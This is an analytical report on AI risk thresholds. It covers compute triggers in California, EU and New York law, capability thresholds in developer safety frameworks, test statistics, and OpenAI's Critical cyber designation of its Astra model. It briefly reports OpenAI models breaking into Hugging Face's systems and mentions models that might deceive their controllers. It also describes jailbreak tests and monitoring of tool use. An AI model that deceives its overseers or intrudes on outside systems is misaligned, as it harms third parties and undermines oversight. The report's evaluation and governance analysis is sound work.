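t = log 10 / log r

This takes about 2.1 years if the requirement falls threefold a year, and about 1.3 years if it falls sixfold. A model the size of Alder could have the capability after about 13 months at the slower rate, or eight months at the faster one. California's SB 53 would then not cover a model as capable as one it had covered about a year before.

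If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold each year, the slower rate, California would have to lower its threshold from 10²⁶ operations to 3.3×10²⁵ after one year, 1.1×10²⁵ after two and 3.7×10²⁴ after three to keep covering that capability. The rate probably differs between capabilities, so no single schedule of cuts would suit them all.

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which Governor Newsom requested after he vetoed an earlier AI bill, lists these efficiency gains among the weaknesses of compute thresholds. It also cites two newer developments.

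Developers increasingly use compute at run time, when the model is answering a question. A model can produce a long chain of reasoning before it answers, which often improves the result. Generating a token takes roughly two operations per parameter, so Alder would use about 2.5×10¹⁴ FLOP on a 500-token answer and a hundred times as much on 50,000 tokens of reasoning. None of this changes its training compute, so its legal status would stay the same even if two users got quite different abilities from it by letting it run for different lengths of time. The laws do count the extra training that teaches a model to reason well, but this can be small compared with the original run.

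The other development is distillation, in which a developer trains a small "student" model on the outputs of a larger parent. For example, a parent with 500 billion parameters that took 10²⁶ FLOP to train might generate a trillion tokens of private training data, using about 10²⁴ FLOP. Training a student with 20 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens, including the new data, would take another 1.8×10²⁴ FLOP. Under the European guidelines, the student's total would be 2.8×10²⁴ FLOP, less than a third of the 10²⁵ threshold, because the parent's own training does not count. If it did, the total would be about 1.03×10²⁶ FLOP.

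There is a reasonable case for leaving the parent model's compute out of a distilled model's total, since otherwise a small model that summarises emails on a phone could be counted as using as much compute as the largest model in the world. But the exclusion also applies to a distilled model that has inherited much of its parent's skill at finding software vulnerabilities. The RAISE Act, as New York's legislature first passed it in June 2025, dealt with this by treating a distilled model as a frontier model if its own training cost more than $5 million.

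The European Commission can designate a capable student model as having systemic risk, but it has to find out about the model first. Under the Commission's current guidelines, developers must notify it only about models that meet the compute thresholds.

### What else a law could measure

The main argument for using compute as a trigger is that it can be known early. Bommasani and colleagues point out that test results are available only after a model is developed, and its effect on society is known only after release. A law that regulates how a company selects its training data cannot depend on a test of the finished model, because by then the company has already selected the data. Knowing early that a law will apply also gives a developer time to prepare.

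A dispute over whether Alder used 3×10²⁵ FLOP should also be easier to settle than one over whether it is dangerous. But outsiders may be unable to check the figure unless they can monitor the data centre or its operator cooperates. Bommasani and colleagues warn that when companies alone decide whether a rule covers them, many may conclude that it doesn't, as happened with an earlier AI policy in New York.

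They class compute as a measure of cost and compare it with three other kinds of metric. A law can use facts about the developer, such as how many employees it has; about the model, such as whether it finds software vulnerabilities in tests; or about the model's impact, such as how many users it has. The EU already uses user counts for online platforms, which face extra scrutiny once they have 45 million monthly users there.

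They mainly advise choosing a metric that fits the law's purpose. A legislature that wants to spare start-ups could set a revenue or staff limit, while one that wants to prevent misuse should look at what the model can do. They are sceptical of company size as a general test, because small companies such as China's DeepSeek can build influential models, and a size limit might catch a huge firm in another industry that is only experimenting with AI.

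SB 53, passed about three months later, nevertheless has a revenue test. It avoids the second problem, because a large bank has no duties unless it also trains a model above 10²⁶ FLOP. It still has the first problem, because a small developer with a very capable model has lighter duties than a large developer with the same model, although the model is no safer with the small developer. The exemption may be worth having to support competition, but it has little to do with risk.

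Model tests and user counts fit the aims of safety policy better than training compute does, but it is unclear which tests are reliable enough to carry legal consequences, and the developer of a freely downloadable model may not know how many people use it. Like the Frontier Model Forum, Bommasani and colleagues would use compute only as a first filter, if at all. They would let regulators replace the metric as well as adjust the threshold.

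A law could avoid a fixed number by defining the frontier in relative terms. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) counts a general-purpose model as frontier if its performance is no more than a year behind the best. Nobody would need to update this definition as compute requirements fell. But a model would stop counting as frontier if its competitors improved enough, even if it could do as much harm as before. The definition also requires a way to compare performance, which a developer could apply with confidence only once the model existed.

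Two compute thresholds might work better than one. The EU requires both notification and more burdensome duties at 10²⁵ FLOP, although notification is easier to comply with and so justifies a lower threshold. The Commission could instead require notification well below 10²⁵ FLOP, which would help it find capable student models and other efficient models. It could then impose the heavier duties on those that did well in tests, and on models above a higher compute threshold of the kind France and Germany want. The Commission would receive more notifications about harmless models, and the AI Office, its part that enforces these rules, would need enough staff to read them.

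## Capability thresholds in developers' safety frameworks

Developers usually define a capability threshold by the kind of help a model could give a particular kind of attacker. Each company chooses its own wording, and a difference of a few words can put the same model over one company's threshold and under another's.

The frameworks have a lot in common. METR compared twelve of them in December 2025 to find shared elements, not to rank them. Besides capability thresholds, it found measures to protect a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) from theft, limits on deployment, and conditions for halting deployment or development. It also compared how the companies test models, who is accountable and how the policies change. Three dangers recur: help with biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research.

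The table summarises what three leading developers had written about those dangers when METR made its comparison. Anthropic has since rewritten its policy.

| Danger | OpenAI, April 2025 | Anthropic, May 2025 | Google DeepMind, September 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons, lower level | High: meaningful help to novices in creating known threats | Significant help to people with basic technical backgrounds | Help to actors with low to medium resources that adds expected harm on a severe scale |
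| Biological and chemical weapons, upper level | Critical: an expert can develop a highly dangerous new threat, or the model can complete the whole process unaided | Substantial help to moderately resourced state programmes | None |
| Cyberattack | High: removes bottlenecks to large-scale operations. Critical: attacks hardened targets without human help | No threshold | Help with high-impact attacks that adds expected harm on a severe scale |
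| AI research, lower level | High: like giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant | Fully automates the work of an entry-level remote researcher | AI progress becomes substantially faster than in the past |
| AI research, upper level | Critical: a superhuman research agent, or progress at five times the 2024 pace | Two years of average progress in one | Fully automates any Google team that works on improving AI, at similar cost |

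### Help for novices with known weapons

The three companies' thresholds are closest on helping amateurs make a biological or chemical weapon. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines a novice as anyone with a basic relevant technical background. Anthropic gives the example of someone with an undergraduate degree in science or engineering. These descriptions cover roughly the same people, and a model that could guide them from an idea to a working weapon would probably cross all three thresholds.

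OpenAI's threshold is about creating a weapon, while Anthropic's is about creating or obtaining one and also deploying it. A model that could teach a novice to grow a dangerous pathogen but not to spread it would be over OpenAI's threshold and arguably under Anthropic's.

Google DeepMind's framework describes potential attackers by their resources rather than their training. A lone researcher with a doctorate in virology and very little money would therefore count as a low-resource attacker, despite not being a novice.

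The companies also use different baselines. OpenAI compares a novice who has the model with one who has unlimited access to the tools of 2021, a pre-AI baseline that doesn't move with each new release. The Anthropic and Google thresholds in the table have no baseline date, so evaluators must decide what help the attacker would otherwise have had.

OpenAI is the most explicit about severity. Its framework is meant to prevent harm on the scale of thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Google DeepMind's threshold refers to "severe scale" without a comparable figure.

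At this level, all three companies require safeguards rather than banning the model outright. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* explains that, before deployment, a system with High capability needs safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk of severe harm. Anthropic's 2025 policy required a set of measures called ASL-3, which included blocking dangerous answers and protecting the model's weights from most kinds of thief. Google DeepMind reviews a safety case, a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable, before an external launch. It also runs early-warning tests with separate alert thresholds, so that it has time to prepare before a model reaches the capability threshold.

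The forum post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* argues that the framework is not much of a commitment because OpenAI does not specify how sure it has to be that its safeguards work. This criticism is fair, because two companies could agree exactly on when a model gives a novice too much help, and one could still release a model with safeguards that the other would reject.

The frameworks' wording differs more above the novice level. OpenAI's Critical level covers a model that experts could use to develop a highly dangerous new agent, or one that could carry out the whole process without human help if connected to laboratory equipment. Anthropic's 2025 threshold concerned state programmes that already employed experts. Its February 2026 policy replaced this with a threshold for novel weapons whose damage could far exceed that of past catastrophes such as COVID-19, and kept the lower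 threshold for people with basic technical backgrounds.

### Cyberattack

The frameworks do not assume the same kind of user in their thresholds for cyberattacks. OpenAI's High level does not specify who is using the model. A model reaches that level if it removes existing bottlenecks to scaling up cyber operations. It could do this by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets, or by automating the discovery and exploitation of useful vulnerabilities.

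OpenAI's Critical level is much more demanding, and a model can reach it in two ways. It might find previously unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened, critical, real-world systems and turn them into working attacks without human intervention. Or it might devise and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets when given only a broad goal. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) paraphrases the level more loosely, as finding unknown vulnerabilities in secure systems or attacking well-protected targets with little or no human guidance. A model that found one flaw in one secure system might qualify under that description, but not under OpenAI's own wording.

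The threshold's wording makes it hard to test. Evaluators cannot responsibly test a model on many real power grids and banks, so they must infer its abilities from simulations and expert judgement. They also have to decide how many systems count as "many". On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that a forthcoming model, Astra, had reached the level.

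It was also unclear what OpenAI should do when a model reached the threshold. At the Critical level, OpenAI requires safeguards during development as well as before release. But the 2025 framework did not set a standard for those safeguards, and required OpenAI to halt further development until it had specified one. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* criticized this gap more than a year before Astra approached the threshold. When that happened, according to Help Net Security, OpenAI introduced isolated test environments, tighter limits on network access, stronger encryption of the weights and more monitoring, and paused any work on the model that did not meet the new requirements. These precautions may well have been sensible, but OpenAI should already have decided on them by then.

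The same post gave another reason for concern about the cyber levels. Cyber is the only one of OpenAI's categories in which reaching a threshold triggers safeguards against misalignment, the problem of a model pursuing aims its developer did not intend. If OpenAI sets its cyber threshold too high, it may also be late in applying these safeguards.

Google DeepMind's cyber threshold depends on how much expected harm the model adds. Suppose criminals attempt 10,000 attacks a year on small companies, 2% succeed, and each success costs the victim $2 million. The expected harm is $400 million a year. A new model, Rowan, cannot find unknown flaws or complete an attack alone, but it writes convincing emails and saves the criminals time. Attempts rise to 13,000 and the success rate to 2.5%, so expected harm rises to $650 million. Google DeepMind would have to decide whether the extra $250 million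 is severe, while OpenAI would have to decide whether Rowan had removed a bottleneck, so they could reach different conclusions.

Anthropic has no cyber threshold for Rowan to cross. Its 2025 policy listed cyber operations as a capability to keep investigating, but set no threshold level and required no safeguards. The February 2026 policy dropped the category, which in practice removed only the duty to monitor. Anthropic can still withhold a model for being too good at hacking, but outsiders cannot tell from its thresholds when it would do so.

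### Automated AI research

A model that speeds up AI research could bring other dangerous capabilities sooner than anyone can prepare for them, though it does no direct damage itself. There is no attacker to describe, so the companies compare the model with their own staff or past rate of progress.

OpenAI and Anthropic have both defined thresholds by comparing models with research staff. OpenAI's High level describes a model that helps as much as giving every researcher an excellent assistant would, relative to how those researchers worked in 2024. Anthropic's lower threshold in 2025 described a model that could do a junior researcher's whole job. A model that was a superb assistant for most tasks but couldn't do anyone's whole job would cross OpenAI's threshold but not Anthropic's.

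The comparisons of pace are more precise. Anthropic estimated that the effective compute of the leading model (its training compute adjusted for better algorithms) grew about 35-fold a year from 2018 to 2024. At that rate, two years of progress in one year would be a 35 × 35 = 1,225-fold increase, or roughly a thousandfold. OpenAI's Critical level includes achieving a generational improvement, such as the step from its o1 model to o3, in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and sustaining that pace for several months.

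Anthropic's upper threshold was twice the normal pace of progress, and OpenAI's is five times. If the pace tripled, Anthropic would have crossed its threshold, while OpenAI would still be well short of its own. The comparison is rough because the companies measure progress in different units and from different years. OpenAI could also reach its Critical level by building a research agent better than human scientists, whatever the pace of progress. This second criterion is useful because a pace threshold is crossed only once progress is already accelerating.

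Anyone who stole a model capable of AI research could use it to build others, so the frameworks put more weight on security. OpenAI requires stronger security controls at its High level, and Google DeepMind recommends better protection for model weights at its AI research levels than at its weapons or cyber levels.

A company may also slow down before a model reaches a threshold. 刘 (2026) reported in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* that Anthropic has postponed pre-training its next model from November 2026 to January 2027 to gain time for safeguards. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has also proposed considering a limit on how fast AI systems improve their successors. That limit would apply to the rate of change, so it could take effect even if no model had a forbidden capability.

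### Thresholds of a different kind

Amazon's 2025 framework follows the usual pattern, with a single threshold for each danger, above which Amazon will not deploy a model without adequate safeguards. Unlike OpenAI's, its cyber threshold specifies who the model would help. A model crosses it if it would let a moderately skilled person discover valuable new vulnerabilities and automate their exploitation, beyond what public tools already allow.

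Microsoft first uses general benchmarks to identify models with frontier abilities, then tests those models in detail for weapons, cyber and autonomy risks. This saves effort, but it could miss a small specialised model that is dangerous in one field and does poorly on the general benchmarks.

Meta's 2025 framework bases its thresholds on catastrophic outcomes, such as the automated takeover of a large company's well-protected network. If a model would significantly help someone bring about such an outcome, Meta will not release the model until it has reduced the risk. If the model would uniquely enable the outcome, Meta will stop development. The word "uniquely" is important because a model is unlikely to meet that condition if another model already provides the same help.

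xAI (2025) measures something else again. Its framework of August 2025 has numerical limits on how the model behaves once its safeguards are working. A model may answer fewer than one in 20 restricted queries, such as requests for help with a weapon. It must also be dishonest less than half the time on MASK, a benchmark of whether a model under pressure contradicts the answers it gives otherwise.

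These numbers are easier to check than phrases such as "meaningful help", but they don't show how dangerous the answers are. A weak model could fail by giving useless advice, and a very capable one could pass while occasionally giving excellent advice. The numbers also don't show how likely a persistent user is to get an answer. If a model answered 4% of restricted queries and each rewording were an independent attempt, a user who tried 20 times would have about a 56% chance of getting at least one answer.

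### DeepSeek's rule for releasing weights

Most of these frameworks assume that the company will run the model on its own servers, where it can monitor users and change the safeguards. DeepSeek, based in Hangzhou, usually lets people download its models. In December 2025, Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* noted that the documentation for its new v3.2 model did not mention any pre-release safety testing. On 3 December 2026, DeepSeek published a summary of a policy for managing systemic risk.

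DeepSeek's framework covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation, and loss of human control. The company judges a model by its tendencies as well as its capabilities, since a model that can deceive people may not tend to do so. It also tests whether its safeguards work.

DeepSeek treats its own website and programming interface as one release channel and downloadable weights as another. According to Exame's *IA chinesa pode barrar o download de suas tecnologias mais avançadas* (2026), approval for one does not cover the other. Downloaded weights do not include the filters on DeepSeek's servers, so the company tests any model it plans to release for download with those filters switched off. This approach has a clear advantage over a framework that applies one threshold to every form of release.

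The company then sorts the model into one of three levels in each risk area. IT之家's *DeepSeek 发布开源 AI 风险管控文件* gives the conditions, and 刘 adds that an ethics committee must approve any release of weights at L2 or above.

| Level | The model's capability in a risk area | Condition for releasing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | Pass the applicable safety evaluations |
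| L2 | At or above the strongest open-weight model, but below the global frontier | Analyse the model against red lines, apply strict safeguards and obtain approval; consider releasing it in stages |
| L3 | At or above the global frontier | As a rule, no release unless the red-line analysis shows an adequate safety margin, which DeepSeek records internally |

A model that lags behind its rivals overall could still be L3 for cyberattacks, and DeepSeek would then have to show a safety margin in that area before releasing the weights. 凤凰网科技's *DeepSeek披露AI系统性风险管理政策，设模型开源红线* (2026) reports that if the remaining risk is unacceptable, DeepSeek can pause the release, substitute another version of the model or remove the dangerous capability.

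The levels are relative, so a model's level can change while the model stays the same. Suppose that on some test of hacking skill the best open-weight model scores 40 and the best model of any kind scores 70. A new DeepSeek model that scores 55 is at L2. If DeepSeek waits six months and the best scores rise to 60 and 85, the same model is at L1, and the policy no longer requires a red-line analysis. This is the moving-baseline problem again. If the model that scored 60 was too dangerous to release, DeepSeek's rule would allow a second dangerous model to be released because the first one already had been.

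The red lines could in principle provide a fixed limit for the two higher levels, but *И в Китай се разтревожиха за безопасността* quotes DeepSeek as basing the red lines mainly on expert judgement and the emerging international discussion. The ethics committee has at least seven members, drawn from management and from teams such as safety, legal affairs and product, and it invites outside experts when necessary. The company keeps the record of the safety margin internal. An outsider may therefore learn that DeepSeek has released an L3 model without being able to see why it thought this safe.

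The policy is still a considerable change. The same Bulgarian article cites an analysis by SemiAnalysis, a research firm, which found published safety test results for only 3.6% of 857 models from nine leading Chinese companies. DeepSeek has committed to a condition under which it would withhold a model, though it has not announced that it will withhold any particular one, and Exame stresses that the company has not abandoned open release. The condition applies before release, the only time it can work, since released weights cannot be recalled.

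### How the frameworks score

METR's comparison shows which subjects the companies cover, and *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* aims to measure how well they cover them. The paper scores twelve frameworks on 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria fall into four groups: identifying risks, analysing and evaluating them, treating them, and governing the whole process.

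Overall scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that combined the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 52%, still well short of the standard that the study derives from older industries. Besides vague risk tolerances, the most common gaps were not specifying the capability at which the company would pause development and not searching systematically for unknown risks.

The absolute scores depend partly on the criteria and their weights, and a framework for a young technology will naturally be less detailed than the rules for a nuclear plant. The study also scores what companies have written down, so a careful company with a short policy could score lower than a careless one with a well-written policy. But these limitations do not easily excuse the missing pause thresholds, because a promise to pause is of little use if nobody can tell when it applies.

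### Can a company rewrite its own threshold?

A company that sets its own threshold can also move it, and is most tempted to do so when a profitable model is about to cross it. Several revisions look suspect for this reason.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) had four levels of risk: Low, Medium, High and Critical. OpenAI could deploy a model only if its risk after safeguards was Medium or lower, and could continue developing it only if that risk was High or lower. The 2025 version kept two levels and replaced these ceilings with a requirement that safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk. It also moved persuasion from the framework to other company policies, and put nuclear and radiological risks into a group for further research.

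In May 2025, Anthropic changed its policy so that ASL-3 security no longer had to protect against theft by sophisticated insiders. The capability threshold stayed the same, but models that crossed it now needed less security. About a week later, Anthropic released the first model to which it applied ASL-3.

The companies' best defence is that the early thresholds were guesses, and some were poor. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a LessWrong post criticising the 2025 rewrite, concedes that one could call the two lower levels non-functional, since every decent model would by then be at least Medium. Its author still missed them, because a four-level scale made it easier to discuss how dangerous a model was before it reached High.

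Google DeepMind's history supports the defence more strongly, because a fixed framework would have missed later developments. The company published its first framework in May 2024 and revised it in February 2025. Semafor's *Google releases new AI safety framework* (2025) explains that extra run-time compute had made models much more capable between the two versions, and that the company expected more AI agents able to use tools and delegate tasks. The new version also addressed models that might deceive the people in control of them.

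Anthropic gave a similar reason for its 2026 rewrite. It had set its thresholds expecting clearer results than the tests could provide. Its models now passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue confidently that they were safe, but passing did not prove that they were dangerous either.

Both sides are right about some of the revisions. Adding a danger or making a vague term measurable is not much evidence of bad faith, even if the change comes late. It is much more suspicious when a company weakens a required action just before it would have to take it. By that standard, Google DeepMind's revision looks good and Anthropic's security change looks bad. OpenAI's 2025 rewrite is mixed. Removing the Low level did no harm, but Medium had marked the most risk that could remain in a deployed model, and its replacement, "sufficiently minimise", is a less definite limit.

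OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) linked the company's stronger safeguards to the evidence about Astra and to an incident in which its models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reported that OpenAI was also rewriting its Preparedness Framework as its models approached or crossed thresholds that in many cases dated from 2023. Critics worry about this kind of timing, but OpenAI was tightening its practices at the same time and had paused some training at its own expense.

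OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) says the company now reviews a model before it moves from research to use by employees, and again before it goes to outside customers. Each review considers the model and its safeguards together, and OpenAI wants stronger evidence at each stage that the model behaves as intended. This process could catch a dangerous model that hasn't crossed any capability threshold. It also leaves more to the judgement of OpenAI's own reviewers, overseen by a committee of its foundation's board.

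California's SB 53 requires a large developer that materially changes its safety framework to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. This makes changes harder to hide, but it does not stop the company from lowering its standards. It would help if the company also promised that any model already in testing when it relaxes a threshold must still meet the old one. The company could then correct its mistakes for future models, but could not relax a threshold to release the current one.

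## From test result to declared crossing

Evaluators can count how often a model breaks into a simulated network, but someone has to decide whether that count puts the model over a capability threshold. Before that decision, the evaluators have to draw out the model's full ability, run the test enough times, compare the result with a baseline and allow for progress before the next test.

### Choosing a test

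Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* describes three common approaches. A relative assessment compares the new model's benchmark scores with those of a model the developer has already judged safe. A bottleneck assessment tests the model for a particular skill that attackers usually lack, such as laboratory technique. In a threat simulation, evaluators work through most of the steps in an attack, from start to finish. This costs more, but they don't have to guess which missing skill would have stopped the attacker.

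Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) built The Last Ones, a simulation of a 32-step attack on a company's network, from reconnaissance to full takeover. AISI estimates that the whole attack would take a human 20 hours. The model being tested starts with access to the network and works alone. The network has no active defenders or defensive tools, and the model faces no penalty for setting off alarms.

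Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026, was the first model to complete all 32 steps. AISI concluded in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* that the model could attack at least small, weakly defended networks once someone had given it access, but would not say whether it could attack well-defended ones.

### Drawing out the model's full ability

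A low score is informative only if the test allowed the model to show its full ability. A model may refuse to attack anything, so testers often switch off its safeguards first. It may also need software tools, repeated attempts or more time, which for a language model mostly means more tokens.

*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of larger token budgets on seven benchmarks. Raising the budget from one million to ten million tokens added an average of 11.7 percentage points on FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems. Nearly doubling the budget on SWE-Bench Pro, a software engineering benchmark, added only 0.3 points. Testers therefore can't apply a standard correction to a score from a small budget.

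AISI allows up to 100 million tokens per run on The Last Ones. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) cites gains of up to 59% when the budget rises from ten million tokens to 100 million. Three of the five models that McFadyen and colleagues compared on this test were still improving when they reached the limit, so their scores depend partly on the token limit AISI set.

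The right testing budget depends on the attacker. McFadyen and colleagues point out that results at high budgets show what a well-resourced attacker could achieve, while results at low budgets show what a poorer one could. A threshold for state-backed hackers should therefore come with a larger budget than one for amateurs. If a threshold has no budget, a tester can pass a model by stopping the test early.

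### Completions by model

| Model | Average steps completed, out of 32 | Full completions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.7 (with 10 million tokens) | 0/10 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 11 | 0/15 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | About 11 | 0/10 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 16 | 0/10 |
| GPT-5.5 | 22 | 2/10 or 3/10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, first checkpoint | 22 | 3/10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | – | 6/10 |

Published figures for Mythos Preview differ because AISI tested two checkpoints, which are versions of a model saved at different points in development. The first completed the attack in three of ten runs. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May, reports that the newer one completed it in six of ten.

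The discrepancy for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 is harder to explain. Anterola and colleagues take 2/10 from OpenAI's documentation, while AISI gives 3/10. The two figures may be for different versions of the model, since The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* labels the model in AISI's chart "GPT-5.5-Cyber", though AISI's text says only GPT-5.5. Or they may come from separate series of runs, in which case a difference of one completion means very little.

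Some of the zeros are weaker evidence than others because few runs used the full token limit. AISI ran Opus 4.5 fifteen times up to ten million tokens, but only five times up to the full 100 million. It ran GPT-5.3 Codex ten times up to the lower limit and five times up to the higher one. If a model needed 50 million tokens to finish, only five runs could have shown that it was able to.

### What ten runs can show

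Suppose a model has a 10% chance of succeeding on each run of a test. The chance that it fails ten times in a row is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. If two institutes each run the same test ten times and both treat any success as a crossing, the chance that they disagree by chance alone is 2 × 0.35 × 0.65, or about 45%. They would both declare a crossing 42% of the time and both find no crossing 12% of the time.

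If each institute increased its runs to 29, it would have a 95% chance of seeing at least one success, and the two would disagree only 9% of the time. The cost need not be prohibitive. On a harder AISI test, the median cost per run was $168 for one model and $429 for another, so 29 runs would cost roughly $5,000 or $12,000.

Extra runs make an "any success" rule stricter. A model that succeeds 1% of the time has about a 10% chance of triggering the rule in ten runs and a 63% chance in 100. An institute that does more runs would therefore restrict more models, even if it hadn't chosen to be more cautious. A rule should state both the number of runs and the success rate that counts as too high.

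Testers can also easily read too much into a score of zero. After ten failures in ten runs, the standard 95% confidence interval for the true success rate extends up to 31%. Anterola and colleagues nevertheless list models that scored 0/10 as having a success rate below 5%. To support that figure with 95% confidence, a tester would need 59 failures in a row.

They are more careful about successes, and note that 2 successes in 10 attempts are consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 3% to 56%. To stop a single noisy result from deciding the matter, they propose that the lowest level of a common cyber threshold should require the lower limit of this interval to be above zero. But one success is always enough to meet that condition, since even 1 in 10 gives a lower limit of about 0.25%, so the rule is the same as "any success".

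Requiring the lower limit to exceed 5% would guard against luck. GPT-5.5 would then cross the threshold if it had completed three runs (a lower limit of 6.7%) but not if it had completed two (2.5%). The published counts differ on this, so whether the model faced restrictions would depend on which count was used.

Even Mythos Preview's improvement from three completions to six could be partly luck. Two series of ten runs on a single model with a 45% success rate would differ by three or more completions about a quarter of the time. Cooling Tower, AISI's simulated attack on an industrial control system, provides better evidence that the newer checkpoint had improved. The first checkpoint could not complete it, and AISI reports that the newer one completed it in three of ten runs.

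### Baselines and the margin for progress

AISI judges models against the time a human expert would need for the same tasks. In its suite of shorter hacking tasks, it timed experts on just over a third and used estimates for the rest. This gives a rough measure of difficulty, but it doesn't show how much the model would help a human attacker. A company whose threshold is based on uplift needs a trial comparing people who have the model with people who don't.

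Evaluators also have to consider how much models may improve before the next test. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of hacking tasks leading models could complete 80% of the time had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Suppose a company tests every six months and wants safeguards in place before its models can complete 20-hour tasks. At that pace, the length of tasks its models can complete would grow about 2.4-fold between tests, so the company should start preparing when they can complete tasks of about eight hours.

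The margin is reliable only if the forecast behind it is accurate. Three months earlier, AISI had estimated a doubling time of eight months, which would have let the company wait until its models reached 12 hours. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded both trends. A company may also need to retest a model it has already assessed, because later training can make the model more capable without a change of name, as with the newer Mythos checkpoint.

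### Who decides, and what counts as doubt

The Frontier Model Forum recommends separating the people who assess a model from those who develop it, and making clear who is accountable for the decision. Under Anthropic's 2025 policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer made the final decision on whether a model needed stronger safeguards. In OpenAI's framework, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation and the company's leadership decides.

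The people who decide whether a model has crossed a threshold need a rule for inconclusive evidence. Suppose a model fails all ten of its runs on The Last Ones. If the rule is that a model stays under the threshold until tests show otherwise, they will pass it. If the rule is instead that someone must show the model's success rate is below 5%, they can't pass it, because ten runs are too few to show that.

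Companies have sometimes taken the second approach and made a precautionary designation, treating a model as over a threshold because their tests can't show that it is under. Anthropic applied its ASL-3 safeguards to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 because it could no longer rule out, as it had for earlier models, that the model could give people with basic technical backgrounds significant help with weapons. It had not established that the model could do this. In July 2025, OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent, a system that can browse the web and carry out tasks, as High in biology, though it said it had no definitive evidence that the system could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm.

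The cost-ratio rule supports this policy when a missed danger would be much worse than a needless restriction. The policy also removes the temptation to keep testing until a profitable release has shipped. But it makes the label less informative, because "High" may mean that a company has found a dangerous capability or only that its tests can no longer rule one out. Another institution should respond differently to each.

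When Anthropic rewrote its policy in 2026, it acknowledged that its precautionary approach had let it act on its own models while it was uncertain, but that this uncertainty left it with a weak case for asking the rest of the industry to act.

### Astra: from "cannot rule out" to Critical

OpenAI's handling of GPT-6 Astra shows how a precautionary designation can become a firm one. On 7 August 2026, after a few days of internal tests and expert assessments, OpenAI said that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level for cyberattacks. On 1 September, OpenAI said in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model had reached that level.

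Some of the new evidence came from benchmarks. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the answers might have been in Astra's training data, so it built another version from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. On this version, Astra did much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and also found and used two previously unknown flaws.

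Experts also had Astra attack a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. In the browser, it built a chain of attacks that could run commands on a computer when the user opened a file. In the operating system, it combined several flaws to give an ordinary user's account full control.

In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the outside evaluator Irregular reached a less dramatic conclusion: the model could consistently find and exploit serious vulnerabilities across a range of targets, but Irregular did not observe successful attacks on "fully hardened targets". The model's evasion score was 52%, against 51% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

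The two assessments may have used different targets or meant different things by "hardened". But OpenAI's definition of Critical refers to "many" hardened systems, and its published examples concern a browser and an operating system. Its decision seems reasonable, since both are hard targets and waiting for proof against many more would have been risky. OpenAI still had to judge how far to generalise, and a committee that read the definition strictly could have left Astra at "cannot rule out".

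### What OpenAI restricted

The most disruptive restrictions came before OpenAI had settled the question. It paused work on Astra that did not meet its new security requirements. On 7 August it also began monitoring all of Astra's tool use, although its general rule covered only training and evaluation. OpenAI estimated that such monitoring added roughly 20% to the computing cost of the activity it covered. Staff were expected to pause the activity if they could not establish within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert was false.

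OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It held back its largest planned run for longer. The threshold doesn't fully explain these pauses, because OpenAI was also responding to the break-in at Hugging Face.

OpenAI restarted the largest run on 28 August, before it declared Astra Critical on 1 September. It released the model on 3 September, after concluding that its safeguards reduced the risk enough. At first, only a small group of testers could use Astra for advanced cybersecurity work. More defenders were to get access later through a programme called Daybreak Blue. For other users, OpenAI trained the model to refuse harmful requests and added monitoring that could stop a task. In tests with prompts designed to get round its safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, and about one in twelve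 succeeded. GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%.

A government that watched only for the word "Critical" would have received its warning on 1 September, after the company had finished most of its preparations. With an alert threshold tied to "cannot rule out", it would have had more than three weeks' notice.

### When models outgrow the test

A test is saturated when the best models score so highly that it can no longer distinguish between them. AISI's suite of shorter hacking tasks is close to this point. Mythos Preview completed all six of the longest tasks on every attempt, even with only 2.5 million tokens for each. AISI knows this low limit understates what models can do, but keeps it because success rates would otherwise be too high to calculate a trend. The suite can therefore help track progress while being nearly useless for showing that a new model is safe.

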